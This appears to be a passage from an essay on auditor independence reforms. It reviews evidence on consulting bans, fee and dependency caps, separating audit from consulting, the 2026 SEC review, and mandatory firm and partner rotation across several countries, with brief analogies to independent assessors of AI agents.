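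Two studies provide separate evidence that inspections mattered. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Act. The firms that left tended to be weaker, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern opinion from the next auditor. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors couldn't be inspected because foreign governments kept American inspectors out. Companies whose auditors faced inspection got more going-concern opinions and showed fewer signs of managed earnings. All of these companies were subject to American securities law, so the ban on consulting can't easily explain the difference.

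Comparing heavy and light buyers of consulting cancels out any change that affected both groups equally, but the other reforms probably affected them differently. Large, complicated companies bought the most consulting and also had the most work to do on their internal controls. If their accounts improved more than other companies' did, the reason could be either the separation rules or the internal-control reforms.

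As described earlier, the prospect of future consulting fees was associated with weaker audits before the Act but not after it. Of the patterns found, this is the closest to what Congress hoped for. It could be because the bans removed a temptation, or because auditors were still tempted but now worried about inspectors.

### How far the fees fell

Non-audit fees fell from more than half of what large US companies paid their auditors around the time of the Act to roughly a fifth later in the decade. Some of that fall came from a wider definition of audit fees and from larger audit bills, rather than from companies buying less advice. In 2003 the SEC began counting related work, such as checking documents for a share sale, as audit fees. Suppose a company pays $1 million for its audit, $200,000 for that related work and $800,000 for advice. Non-audit fees are 50% of the total under the old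 definition and 40% under the new one. If new work on internal controls then raises the audit bill from $1.2 million to $2 million, the share drops to 29%, although the company is buying the same advice.

The large firms had also started to leave consulting before they had to. Ernst & Young sold its consulting business in 2000, and KPMG took its own public in 2001. PricewaterhouseCoopers was selling its consulting business to IBM when the Act passed. The SEC's *Independence Reference Materials* (2017) list a letter dated 30 July 2002, the day President Bush signed the Act, to both companies about the sale.

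Companies even cut back on services their auditors could still legally provide. Maydew and Shackelford (2005), in *The Changing Role of Auditors in Corporate Tax Planning*, found that the fees large companies paid their auditors for tax work were about equal to their audit fees in 2001 but about a quarter of them by 2004. Rising audit fees explain part of this drop, but the researchers found no general fall in spending on tax advice and concluded that companies had moved the work to other firms. Congress had let audit committees decide whether to allow tax services, so the committees, or the investors watching them, went further than the law required.

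### Lennox's study of the tax restrictions

In 2005 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) added its own limits on tax services. An auditor could no longer take a fee that depended on the tax saved, sell a client an aggressive tax-avoidance scheme, or do the personal taxes of executives who oversaw the client's accounts. Ordinary tax work stayed legal, but the auditor had to give the audit committee more information before the committee approved it.

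The Board's restrictions on auditors' tax services are a much cleaner test than the Act itself, because they changed the rules on one kind of service after most of the other reforms had begun. Purchases of tax services from auditors dropped significantly once the restrictions came in, but not at every company. In *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Clive Lennox compared companies that cut their purchases sharply with companies that didn't, before and after the change.

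The study measured audit quality by misstatements in the accounts overall, misstatements concerning tax, and the auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern opinion. If tax fees had been making auditors lenient, the companies that cut them should have had fewer misstatements and more going-concern opinions than the comparison group. If auditors had been reviewing their own tax advice too leniently, the improvement should have been clearest in the tax figures. Lennox found no improvement on any of the three measures.

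The result doesn't fit either side's view. If tax work taught auditors as much as supporters of joint services believe, audits should have become worse when companies took the work elsewhere, and Lennox didn't find that either. Tax work could also have both helped and harmed audits, with the two effects cancelling out.

The finding has limits. Each company's directors decided whether to cut its tax purchases, and directors who react strongly to a new rule may differ from those who carry on as before. Comparing each group with its own past removes constant differences between the groups, but not the effect of directors tightening controls generally that year. Misstatements are also rare, so the study could have missed a small effect. By 2005, audit committees had already dropped a lot of tax work voluntarily, perhaps including the most troubling contracts.

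The study also does not show that the other bans were pointless. An auditor who designs a client's accounting system has to rely on that system throughout the audit, while tax advice affects a narrower set of figures.

### The European cap on non-audit fees

Unlike a ban, the EU's cap lets an auditor sell permitted services to a company it audits, but limits the fees for them to 70% of the average the company paid for its last three audits. A company that paid €300,000, €400,000 and €500,000, an average of €400,000, may pay its auditor up to €280,000 for other services in the following year.

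The cap therefore reduces self-interest but doesn't prevent self-review, because an auditor can still charge €20,000 for advice and then audit the result, provided the service isn't on the banned list. The cap also doesn't limit the audit fee, which may itself be large enough to be worth protecting.

Because the limit is tied to the audit fee, a company can raise it by paying more for its audit. Suppose the company wants €350,000 of advice each year, which is €70,000 too much. It can buy the excess from another firm, as the EU intended. It could also stay within the cap by paying €500,000 a year for its audit, but that would make the auditor more dependent on the client. Relabelling is cheaper still. If the auditor moves €42,000 a year of borderline work, such as extra testing of controls, into the audit bill, then after three years the average audit fee is €442,000 and the cap is €309,400.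 The remaining €308,000 of advice fits under the cap, and the auditor's total income from the client is unchanged.

A rise in audit fees after the cap does not prove that companies did this. Auditors might have had to do more work, or they might have been underpricing audits to win consulting work and now had to charge the full cost. A researcher would need the hours behind each bill to tell these explanations apart. If audit fees rose most at companies just over the 70% line, and hours did not increase, the rise would be hard to explain innocently.

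The effect of the cap on audit quality is even harder to isolate. The Regulation applied from June 2016, and the cap is based on average fees over three years, so it first affected most companies in their 2020 accounts. By then the list of banned services and compulsory changes of audit firm had been in force for several years, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, which disrupted audits and company profits. New auditors often charge less at first, which lowers the average and so tightens the cap at companies that have just switched.

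Some firms acted before the cap could affect them. KPMG's British firm announced in November 2018 that it would phase out advisory work for the companies it audited in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies. From March 2020, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, replaced the list of banned services with a short list of permitted ones. It became illegal for auditors of public-interest entities to sell those clients almost any other service, so the cap had little further effect.

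Ratzinger-Sakel and Schönberger had already doubted that the new rules would achieve much in *Restricting Non-Audit Services in Europe – The Potential (Lack of) Impact of a Blacklist and a Fee Cap on Auditor Independence and Audit Quality* (2015). Research on fees has not identified 70% as the point at which an auditor's judgement starts to suffer. Most of those studies fit a straight line, which cannot show such a point. The cap probably limits the most lopsided relationships. When fees are steady, it holds non-audit work to about 41% of an auditor's income from a client, compared with 52% at Enron.

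### Caps on dependence

A fee-dependency cap limits how much of an assessor's total income comes from one client, which more directly addresses the danger DeAngelo described. The EU's 15% test at first mainly triggers extra scrutiny. IESBA's code now requires an audit firm to give up a public-interest client that has supplied more than 15% of its fees for five years in a row, except in unusual circumstances. The British limit for public-interest clients is 10%.

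These limits hardly constrain the largest firms. One with annual fees of £4 billion could earn £400 million from a single client before it reached even the British limit, far more than any company pays for an audit. The limit is severe for a new firm. An assessor of AI agents with five clients that pay equal fees gets 20% of its income from each, so it would exceed the limit with all of them.

The evidence is about auditors' financial dependence on their clients, not fee caps themselves, and many of the findings vary with whose income the researchers measured. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 2010) exam.ines individual auditors, which is possible because auditors in China sign reports personally. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients that made up more of their personal portfolio. From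 2001 to 2004, after China had tightened its regulation and made lawsuits easier, they were more likely to criticise those clients' accounts.

That fits the American finding that local offices were stricter with their larger clients, since American auditors already faced serious legal risks. But lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Hope and Langli (2010), in *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, studied private companies in Norway, where auditors are seldom sued, and found no sign that higher fees made them more lenient. Perhaps reputation or professional habit was enough to keep auditors there from going easy on clients who paid more.

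A cap on the firm's income would not have addressed the Chinese problem before 2001 or David Duncan's dependence on Enron. Limits on how much a partner's pay depends on one client would come closer to addressing Duncan's dependence.

### Separating audit from consulting inside the firm

After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended in *Statutory Audit Services Market Study* (2019) that the four largest firms run audit and consulting as separate operations under the same ownership. The Financial Reporting Council set out how in *Principles for Operational Separation of Audit Practices* (2020), and gave Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC until June 2024 to finish. The firms agreed to this voluntarily.

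Each firm has an audit board, with a majority of independent members, that oversees the audit practice. The practice keeps its own profit and loss account and pays market prices for specialists it borrows from the rest of the firm. Audit partners' total pay should not persistently exceed the profit from auditing, so consultants can't keep subsidising them. Quality of work has to be the most important factor in setting their pay. Selling advice to a client should therefore not increase an audit partner's bonus.

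This is stronger than the firewalls at the Indian rating agencies, which didn't prevent higher ratings for companies that bought other services. Unlike a ban on advising audit clients, it also addresses the distraction that Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer described. But some self-interest remains, because partners still share one firm and one brand, and an audit partner who loses an important client has to explain the loss to colleagues.

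The FRC's inspection results improved somewhat as the firms were separating. At the seven largest British audit firms, the share of inspected audits that were good or needed only limited improvement rose from 67% in 2019/20 to 75% in 2021/22. But three of the seven weren't part of the scheme, and the other four hadn't finished separating. All seven were also spending heavily to fix problems that inspectors had already found. The FRC doesn't pick audits at random, so the mix can change from year to year. It also designed the separation and grades the audits, which creates a self-review threat. Comparing the four firms with the next largest would be more convincing, though the two groups audit very different companies.

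### What the rules cost

The simplest drawback of separation rules is that auditors know less about their clients. *Auditor-Provided Nonaudit Services and Audit Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Knechel and Sharma, 2012) found that before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that bought more nonaudit services from their auditor got their audits finished sooner, with no sign that quality suffered. The link weakened after the Act. This suggests that auditors lost knowledge of their clients, although new work on internal controls slowed audits in the same period.

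Audit and consulting businesses are hard to separate. EY planned to split into a separate company for each worldwide, but the plan collapsed in April 2023 after its American leaders refused to go ahead. One of the main disputes was over the tax specialists, whom both sides wanted. Auditors of a multinational need people who understand its taxes, and a firm that sells no tax advice may struggle to keep those people.

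Separation rules also leave a company with fewer audit firms to choose from. Suppose only four firms are big enough to audit an international bank. One is the current auditor, another built the bank's accounting system, and a third runs part of its internal audit. If the bank wants a new auditor, only one firm can start immediately, and that firm knows it has no immediate competitor. The bank can give itself more choice by ending the other contracts early, but it has to plan this a year or more ahead. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office for *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), 82% of large public companies said they had no more than three firms to choose from. Independence rules were only one cause, since there were only four giant firms to begin with.

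The same could easily happen with AI agents if the few firms able to test them also build or sell them. A strict ban on conflicted assessors would then leave the bank with no assessor.

### The American rules in 2026

The SEC has announced a review of its auditor independence rules but has not proposed or adopted any loosening of them in 2026. In July its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described three steps, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026): updating the staff's published answers to common questions, working with the PCAOB to align its independence rules with the SEC's, and possibly revisiting the SEC's own rules. Hohl said that a proposal on the SEC's own rules would come in 2027 at the earliest.

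The first step can't change the law. It would replace answers in the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), which states that they are only the staff's views. The answers were last updated in June 2019.

The second step is further along. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's ethics and independence standards as a temporary measure. In June it asked the public whether it should update them, according to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. Its staff are now writing a proposal for the board to consider in the first quarter of 2027. The project description in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* covers both whether to keep the old standards and whether to amend the board's newer rules.

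Hohl argues that the rules have become hard to apply. Companies and audit firms keep asking the SEC's staff how the rules affect particular deals, and a wrong answer can be expensive for both. Some of the PCAOB's old standards directly contradict newer SEC rules. Ho also reports that the chairman and an audit committee member of one company complained to Hohl that independence restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. By Hohl's account, they argued that having a choice of auditor itself helps protect investors.

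Technology has added to the confusion. In an interview quoted in The Dig's *Auditor independence*, Hohl said that the difficult cases arise when an audit firm works with a company it doesn't audit, but which relies on one of the firm's audit clients. For example, an audit firm might team up with a software company to sell an invoice-paying agent that runs on a model from an AI company the firm audits. The firm's sales would then help its own audit client. The rules clearly forbid a direct business relationship with an audit client, but they are less clear about an indirect one like this.

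Private equity firms are also buying into accounting firms. Hohl wants them to invest in auditing so that companies have more audit firms to choose from. The Dig, a newsletter written by a former auditor and consultant, argues that these investors are more interested in advisory and tax work. It also argues that accounting firms and regulators revive the same arguments for looser rules whenever the firms want more business from their clients. It notes that Hohl and the PCAOB's chairman are both retired partners of EY, one of the firms that would benefit. Those ties are a familiarity threat, but the two sets of rules still contradict each other.

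If the PCAOB dropped all its independence rules, the 2005 tax restrictions that Lennox studied would go too. Auditors would still be barred from selling tax shelters to audit clients for a share of the savings, the most specific danger raised in The Dig, because the SEC's Rule 2-01 separately bans contingent fees for any service to an audit client. But Rule 2-01 has no direct equivalent of the PCAOB's rules against selling aggressive tax schemes for an ordinary fee or doing executives' personal taxes. For those services, the SEC would have to rely on its general test, under which it considers, among other things, whether a service would leave auditors auditing their own work or acting as the client's advocate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

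A general test of that kind gives the SEC flexibility, but it is harder to enforce than a plain ban because the regulator has to prove its case each time and the audit firm can dispute the facts. Lennox's result suggests that ordinary audits may not suffer much if the tax restrictions are removed. It is weaker evidence about rare, very aggressive schemes, which the PCAOB was trying to stop.

Replacing the old standards could make the rules stricter or looser, depending on what replaces them. Accountants' own professional body wrote the old standards in the 1980s and 1990s, and some investors have criticised them as too friendly to the industry.

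When the SEC last eased its rules, in 2020, it did not change the main list of banned services. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Updating Auditor Independence Framework* lists the proposed changes: which affiliates of a client count, how far back to check a company that is about to go public, whether an auditor's student loan from a client matters, and how to handle accidental breaches after a merger. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), which represents audit firms, said the changes did not weaken independence because they focused the rules on relationships more likely to threaten it. That is a fair description of the student loan change, but the affiliate changes are more debatable because they let auditors sell previously banned services to some companies related to their clients.

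On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that an auditor report on their internal controls. The proposal would raise the size threshold for the strictest category of company from $700 million to $2 billion (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026). It wouldn't change who may audit a company or what else the auditor may sell. If the SEC adopts it, companies just below the new threshold will lose one of the 2002 reforms and keep the others, so researchers could try to separate the effects of reforms that Congress introduced together.

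## What mandatory rotation changed

Bans and fee caps limit what an auditor can sell a client, but they let the same firm stay for decades. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the study of rotation that Congress ordered in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, found that large American companies had kept their auditors for an average of 22 years, and that about a tenth had used the same firm for more than 50 years. A rotation rule ends the relationship after a set number of years, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

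Supporters of mandatory rotation argue that a new auditor has no past judgments to defend or long relationship with the client to protect. Rotation also limits how long an auditor can earn fees from a client, so the auditor has less to lose by being strict, and it knows that a rival will soon review the same accounts.

Opponents of rotation argue that a new auditor knows the client least. In DeAngelo's terms, rotation should raise the chance of reporting a fault but lower the chance of finding one, at least at first. Suppose a long-serving auditor finds 80% of faults and reports 70% of those, or 56% of all faults. A new auditor reports 90% of the faults it finds, but for its first three years it finds only 60%, so it reports 54% of all faults. Once it knows the client as well as the old auditor did, it finds 80% and reports 72% of all faults. Its average is about 67% over a ten-year term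 but only about 59% over a four-year term. A short limit can therefore lose most of the benefit of rotation, even if rotation makes auditors more honest.

The client still picks and pays the new firm, and the old one may keep working for the client in another role. Some of the people GAO interviewed worried that an auditor near the end of its term would focus on the consulting it could sell the client afterwards.

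### Why voluntary changes mislead

Many companies change auditors without being required to, and those that do are often in trouble. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* compares companies that changed auditors in the middle of an audit with companies that changed earlier in the year. Those that changed mid-audit were riskier and more likely to announce a restatement or get a going-concern opinion in the new auditor's first year. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute these problems to the change, because the new auditor didn't make the companies risky.

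Other companies change auditors to get a more favorable opinion. The American Accounting Association describes a large study of distressed US companies, most of which shopped for an auditor's opinion. Shopping made a going-concern opinion less likely, while misstatements increased. Voluntary changes can therefore make new auditors look stricter or more lenient than they are, depending on which companies are in the sample. Long relationships also look better than they are if companies with clean accounts have no reason to leave their auditors.

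The collapse of Andersen came closer to a test of mandatory rotation, because it forced many companies to find a new auditor at once. GAO counted the large companies that restated their accounts because of errors or fraud. In 2002, 3.9% of those that had changed auditors restated, compared with 1.2% of those that hadn't. The new auditors may have found mistakes that the old ones had missed or tolerated, but Andersen's work may also have been unusually poor. Some restatements followed SEC investigations, and in most cases GAO couldn't tell who had found the error. The counts were also small, with only eight companies restating in the first group and nine in the second.

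### The American study and the abandoned proposal

GAO's main survey results on mandatory rotation come from 74 audit firms with at least ten public clients each, and from 201 finance chiefs and 191 audit committee chairs at Fortune 1000 companies. About 85% of the firms and 92% of the finance chiefs expected the costs of rotation to exceed its benefits. About 79% of each group thought changing auditors made a failed audit more likely in the early years, and most of those with a view said a new firm needed at least two or three years to learn a client's business.

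GAO combined the most common answers into an estimate of what a forced change would add to the first year's costs.

| Extra cost in the first year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Additional audit work, as a share of a normal year's audit | 21% | 39% |
| The audit firm's marketing, as a share of the first-year fee | 6% | 11% |
| The company's search for an auditor, as a share of the first-year fee | 1% | 14% |
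| The company's help for the new auditor, as a share of the first-year fee | 11% | 39% |
| Total, compared with a normal year's audit | 43% | 128% |

For an audit that normally costs $1 million, the low estimate raises the first-year fee to $1.21 million and adds 18% of that for the other three items, for a total of about $1.43 million. The high estimate totals $2.28 million. If a company changed auditors every ten years, the extra cost would average 4% to 13% of its normal audit fee per year. Audit fees at the large companies GAO checked averaged 0.04% of operating costs.

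These were forecasts by people with an interest in the answer. Under mandatory rotation, audit firms would lose their long-standing clients, and finance chiefs would have to explain their accounts to new auditors. Even so, some of their answers favoured rotation. A third of the finance chiefs said the wish to keep a client put at least moderate pressure on the partner in charge of the audit when handling a serious accounting problem, but only 18% expected this under a rotation rule. Among the audit firms, 28% reported such pressure without rotation and 18% expected it with rotation.

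In the most worrying forecast, about 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their best staff to other clients during their final years with a company, and most of those firms agreed that this would make a failed audit more likely.

GAO advised waiting several years to see what the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley achieved. It was fairly certain that rotation would add costs but found the benefits harder to predict. Most of the investors, regulators and consumer advocates it interviewed also opposed mandatory rotation at that point, so opposition extended beyond those who would have to pay for it. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman serving as a court-appointed monitor, had already imposed ten-year rotation on the telecoms company WorldCom after its accounting fraud, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation*.

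In August 2011 the PCAOB reopened the question of whether to require rotation. Its inspectors kept finding faulty audits that might have come from auditors putting management's interests ahead of investors'. According to JD Supra, the board argued that rotation would stop firms from treating each new client as a long-term source of income. James Doty, its chairman, spoke of "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". But faulty audits can have many causes, and the board hadn't shown that they were more common when firms kept the same client for a long time. Daniel Goelzer, a board member, had "serious doubts" that rotation was practical or worth its cost, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

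Many companies and audit firms objected. They said rotation could make audits worse and would override the directors responsible for choosing an auditor, according to *The Return of the Activist PCAOB?* by Financial Executives International, which testified against the idea. Congress held hearings, and in July 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid a rotation rule, but the bill never became law. In February 2014 Doty said the board had no active project on term limits, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation*.

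### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it offers evidence on what happens once the rule is routine. Originally, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. After nine years, the audit firm had to leave for at least three years.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less, or about 28% less per hour. They charged more than normal in later years and recovered more than the discount. This is the low-balling that DeAngelo described. Most of the audit firms in the American survey had said a limit on their tenure would make them charge for the extra work immediately, but the Italian firms waited, perhaps because nine years was long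 enough to earn the money back.

Outgoing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their final year, which may mean they took advantage of a client they were about to lose. They didn't cut their effort or do worse work. On this evidence, the American firms were too pessimistic about final years. An outgoing firm still has a reputation to protect, and its successor will soon read the same accounts.

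The quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Cameran and colleagues conclude that rotation costs money and makes audits worse, so the Italian evidence doesn't support it. An older Italian study also found that the stock market regulator was more likely to caution auditors in the first year, according to Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*. GAO had doubts about research in Italy that reached similar conclusions, and the regulator disputed its data and methods.

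Another study of the same rule, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013), allows a more favourable reading. It compared the auditor's three terms and found that audit quality was best in the third. According to Bocconi University, the researchers' explanation is that the auditor wants the client to renew during the first two terms but has to leave after the third whatever it does.

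Both explanations predict that audits improve over the nine years, and both could easily be right. If the improvement comes from learning, rotation loses that knowledge. If it comes from the auditor having nothing left to win in the final term, the limit itself causes the improvement, because a company that could renew forever would never have a final term. If the American firms were right, learning should level off after two or three years. An improvement between the second term and the third is therefore better evidence for incentives, though auditors may go on learning more slowly.

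Italians who worked under the rule seem to have liked it more than the research might suggest. In a 2002 Bocconi survey, 69% of managers approved of it and only 14% had a negative view. The regulator told GAO that rotation had helped investors' confidence, but that it worried about the quality of the work because companies used the renewals every three years to push fees down.

### The Spanish rule that nobody had to follow

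Spain became a standard example of failed rotation. Its 1988 audit law set a nine-year limit, which Parliament removed in 1995. In 2002 the head of the American accountants' professional body told Congress that Spain had dropped the rule after finding that it didn't achieve its goals. GAO repeated a Spanish official's explanation that the rule had already increased competition and that training new auditors was expensive.

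*Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2007) traced the history of the Spanish law through parliamentary hearings, newspapers and the profession's own documents, and found that no company ever had to change its auditor under it. The law's rotation requirement was repealed in 1995, two years before the first compulsory change was due. An often-cited study of the harm done by Spanish rotation used mathematical models and computer simulations, with no data from Spanish audits. Accountants abroad were citing Spain as a warning against rotation while Spanish politicians were discussing whether to bring it back.

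The repeal limits what can be learned from *Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence?* (Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera, 2009). The study compared auditors' treatment of financially distressed companies before and after 1995 and found no sign that auditors were readier to issue going-concern opinions while the limit was law. This tests whether auditors become stricter when they know they will have to leave, but in the early 1990s their departure was still years away. The study couldn't test how new auditors behave after a forced change, because no forced changes took place.

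Canada tried a different design for much longer. After a bank failed in 1923, each bank had to have two audit firms, and the same pair could not do more than two audits in a row. One of the two then had to step aside for at least two years. Many banks rotated among three firms, and the firm that was out kept following the bank's affairs so that it could return. Each rotation brought in a fresh view while keeping auditors who knew the bank, but two banks in Alberta still failed in 1985. Canada dropped the system in 1991, partly because many people thought it cost more than it was worth.

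### South Korea's six-year limit

South Korea required listed companies to change audit firms after six years, and forced changes took place between 2006 and 2010. Korean companies disclose their auditors' hours as well as their fees, so researchers can see whether auditors who charged more also worked more hours.

Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, found no significant change in discretionary accruals. By this measure, accounts audited after a forced change of firm looked no better or worse than those of companies with long-serving auditors before the rule, or of companies that had changed by choice. Audit fees after a forced change were higher than before the rule but lower than at companies that kept their auditors, so new firms were again offering discounts. Fees and audit hours also rose at companies that hadn't rotated. Kwon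 and colleagues take this to mean the rule affected the whole market, but another reform in the same years could have caused the increase.

More encouragingly, Lee, of Sungkyunkwan University, found that auditors who took over under the rule were more likely, in their first year, to issue a first going-concern opinion to a distressed company. Both results could be right, since accruals reflect how management kept the accounts, while a going-concern opinion reflects what the auditor was willing to report. But new auditors might also warn more often because they can't yet tell which struggling clients will survive. Ruling that out would require checking how many of the companies failed.

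Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, concluded that Korea's rotation rule "did not have the desired effect". They found better accounts where auditors had served longer, and where a company moved from a smaller firm to one of the four largest. If they are right, the choice of new auditor matters a good deal.

### The EU's rule

The EU has limited audit firms' tenure since 2016, but it phased in the first forced changes. Companies that had used the same auditor for at least 20 years when the law came into force could not reappoint it after June 2020, and those with 11 to 20 years had until June 2023. Researchers therefore have only a few years of data, and 2020 was an unusual year for company accounts.

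Some countries let a company keep its auditor beyond ten years if it holds a public tender. Companies there that change auditors at ten years have partly chosen to, which brings back the problem with voluntary changes. Germany allowed these extensions, then withdrew them in 2021 after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, which had used the same auditor for about a decade.

Earlier research is a poor substitute. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, which studies the Regulation's effect on fees in Spain, discusses research on Spanish audits from 1998 to 2010, when no company had to rotate. The researchers predicted that mandatory rotation would raise costs without necessarily improving audits. ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, reviewed the evidence from other countries before the EU rule took effect and called it inconclusive. It found some evidence that rotation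 makes auditors look more independent, but most research found no matching improvement in the audits. ICAS represents accountants, who mostly opposed rotation, but the Italian and Korean studies don't contradict its summary.

### Changing only the partner

A rule can instead require a new partner in charge but let the client keep the same audit firm. The new partner has a fresh view of the client but can still read the files and talk to the old team. The new partner also has a reason to defend the firm's past verdicts, so changing partners does less to address self-review than changing firms.

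The evidence most favourable to rotation comes from China, where audit partners have to rotate after five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, 2014) uses data on audit adjustments, the corrections that an auditor makes a company enter before it publishes its accounts. If a company drafts a profit of 50 million yuan and the auditor's corrections reduce it to 42 million, the adjustment is 8 million. Adjustments reflect an auditor's work much more directly than discretionary accruals do. They were more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The last-year result suggests that partners take more care before a colleague sees their work, whereas American firms had predicted that they would neglect it.

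*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found that, on average, audits in the United States did not get worse as a partner's term went on, and found little sign that a new partner improved them. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the study used confidential PCAOB data on 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, including 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. After a change, audit hours rose and fees fell, then both moved back over the next few years. The firms had incoming partners shadow outgoing ones before taking over, which preserves knowledge but may also pass on the outgoing partner's blind spots.

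By contrast, *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* finds significantly higher fees and later audit reports just after a compulsory change. The effects were stronger at audit firms outside the largest four, most of which are not in the data used by Gipper and colleagues. Smaller firms have fewer partners who know a given industry, so a forced change probably costs them more.

An earlier version of the American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), also looked at companies that changed audit firms. Those changes were more disruptive than mandatory changes of partner and more likely to affect audit quality. But they were voluntary, so some of the disruption may have come from whatever made the companies switch.

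Differences in legal liability could explain why partner rotation helped in China and not in the United States. American auditors already faced lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, which left less for rotation to improve. Chinese partners also sign audit reports personally, so a successor who finds a mistake embarrasses a named individual. American audit firms didn't have to name the partner in charge until 2017. But liability can't be the full explanation, because auditors in Italy and South Korea also face fewer lawsuits than American ones, and most studies there found that changing the firm brought no improvement. The loss of knowledge when a whole firm leaves fits that result better.

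Market concentration may matter too. In 2003 the four largest firms audited companies that made 99% of American public company sales, and 94% of the audit committee chairs who used one of the four told GAO they wouldn't realistically consider a firm outside that group. Some people GAO interviewed thought the four had become so alike that replacing one with another would bring less of a fresh view than it used to. No study described here directly measures how liability or concentration affects rotation. Both explanations are only plausible, because the studies cover so few countries and almost every one measures quality differently.

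Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, explains why it's hard to say whether a country that already rotates audit partners gains from rotating firms as well. Rotating both brings in new auditors more often and may make outgoing auditors more critical, but it also gives auditors less reason to make the effort to learn about a client they will soon leave.

### When the regulator picks the auditor

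Ordinary rotation changes the auditor but still lets the client choose the next one. South Korea has also had a regulator choose. Until 1984 the accountants' institute assigned an auditor to every company, but auditors who were guaranteed clients had little reason to do good work, and the government let companies choose. Competition then seemed to produce poor audits as well. In 1991 the regulator began to appoint auditors for selected companies, such as those with very high debts or a bad record in earlier reviews.

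*Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) describes how the regulator ranked audit firms, mainly by size, and companies by assets, then matched them in order. The top firm got the largest company, the second firm got the second largest, and so on, starting again with the top firm when the regulator ran out of firms. A company could hardly predict its auditor, so it had no chance to shop for one.

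The appointed auditors did no better on most measures than auditors whom companies had chosen. They worked fewer hours, their clients had larger discretionary accruals, and their rate of qualified opinions did not differ significantly. An earlier study had found smaller accruals under appointed auditors, but it compared companies the regulator had selected with companies it had never selected. The benefit disappeared when Bae and colleagues also compared the selected companies with themselves in other years.

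Bae and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. An appointment usually lasted only a year or two, after which the company could keep the auditor. Companies did so about half the time, so an appointed auditor still had a reason to please them. The results were similar, though, for appointments that lasted more than three years, after which the auditor had to leave. However, *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* found that between 1994 and 2002 investors responded more favourably to profits that an assigned auditor had checked.

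Neither this system nor the six-year limit stopped the scandals. South Korea adopted another scheme after a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding and still had it when the government reviewed it in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*. A company chooses its own auditor for six years, and a financial regulator then appoints one for the next three. The scheme covers listed companies and large unlisted ones. Ji's *Four Years of Accounting Reform* reports that more than half of companies had come under it by its fourth year.

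Companies complained mainly about fees, since they have to pay what the appointed firm asks. The average audit fee at a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, Asia Economy reports. One company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in one year. But the same reforms also set standard audit hours and tightened internal control rules, so appointed auditors account for only part of the average increase.

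In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim link the scheme to better accounts, measured by how much companies smooth their profits from year to year. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* (2025) makes several comparisons that help separate the effect of a new auditor from the effect of a new way of choosing one.

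| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with appointed auditors and other companies, before and after the scheme began | The auditor, who chose it, and often the amount of work | Quality improved more at companies with appointed auditors |
| Appointed auditors and freely chosen ones that had served equally long | Who chose the auditor | No significant difference overall, but better quality where appointed auditors put in more effort |
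| The last year of an appointment and the first year after it | Who chose the auditor, and often the auditor | Quality fell |
| Companies that changed auditors because an appointment ended and companies that changed for other reasons | Why the auditor left | No significant difference |

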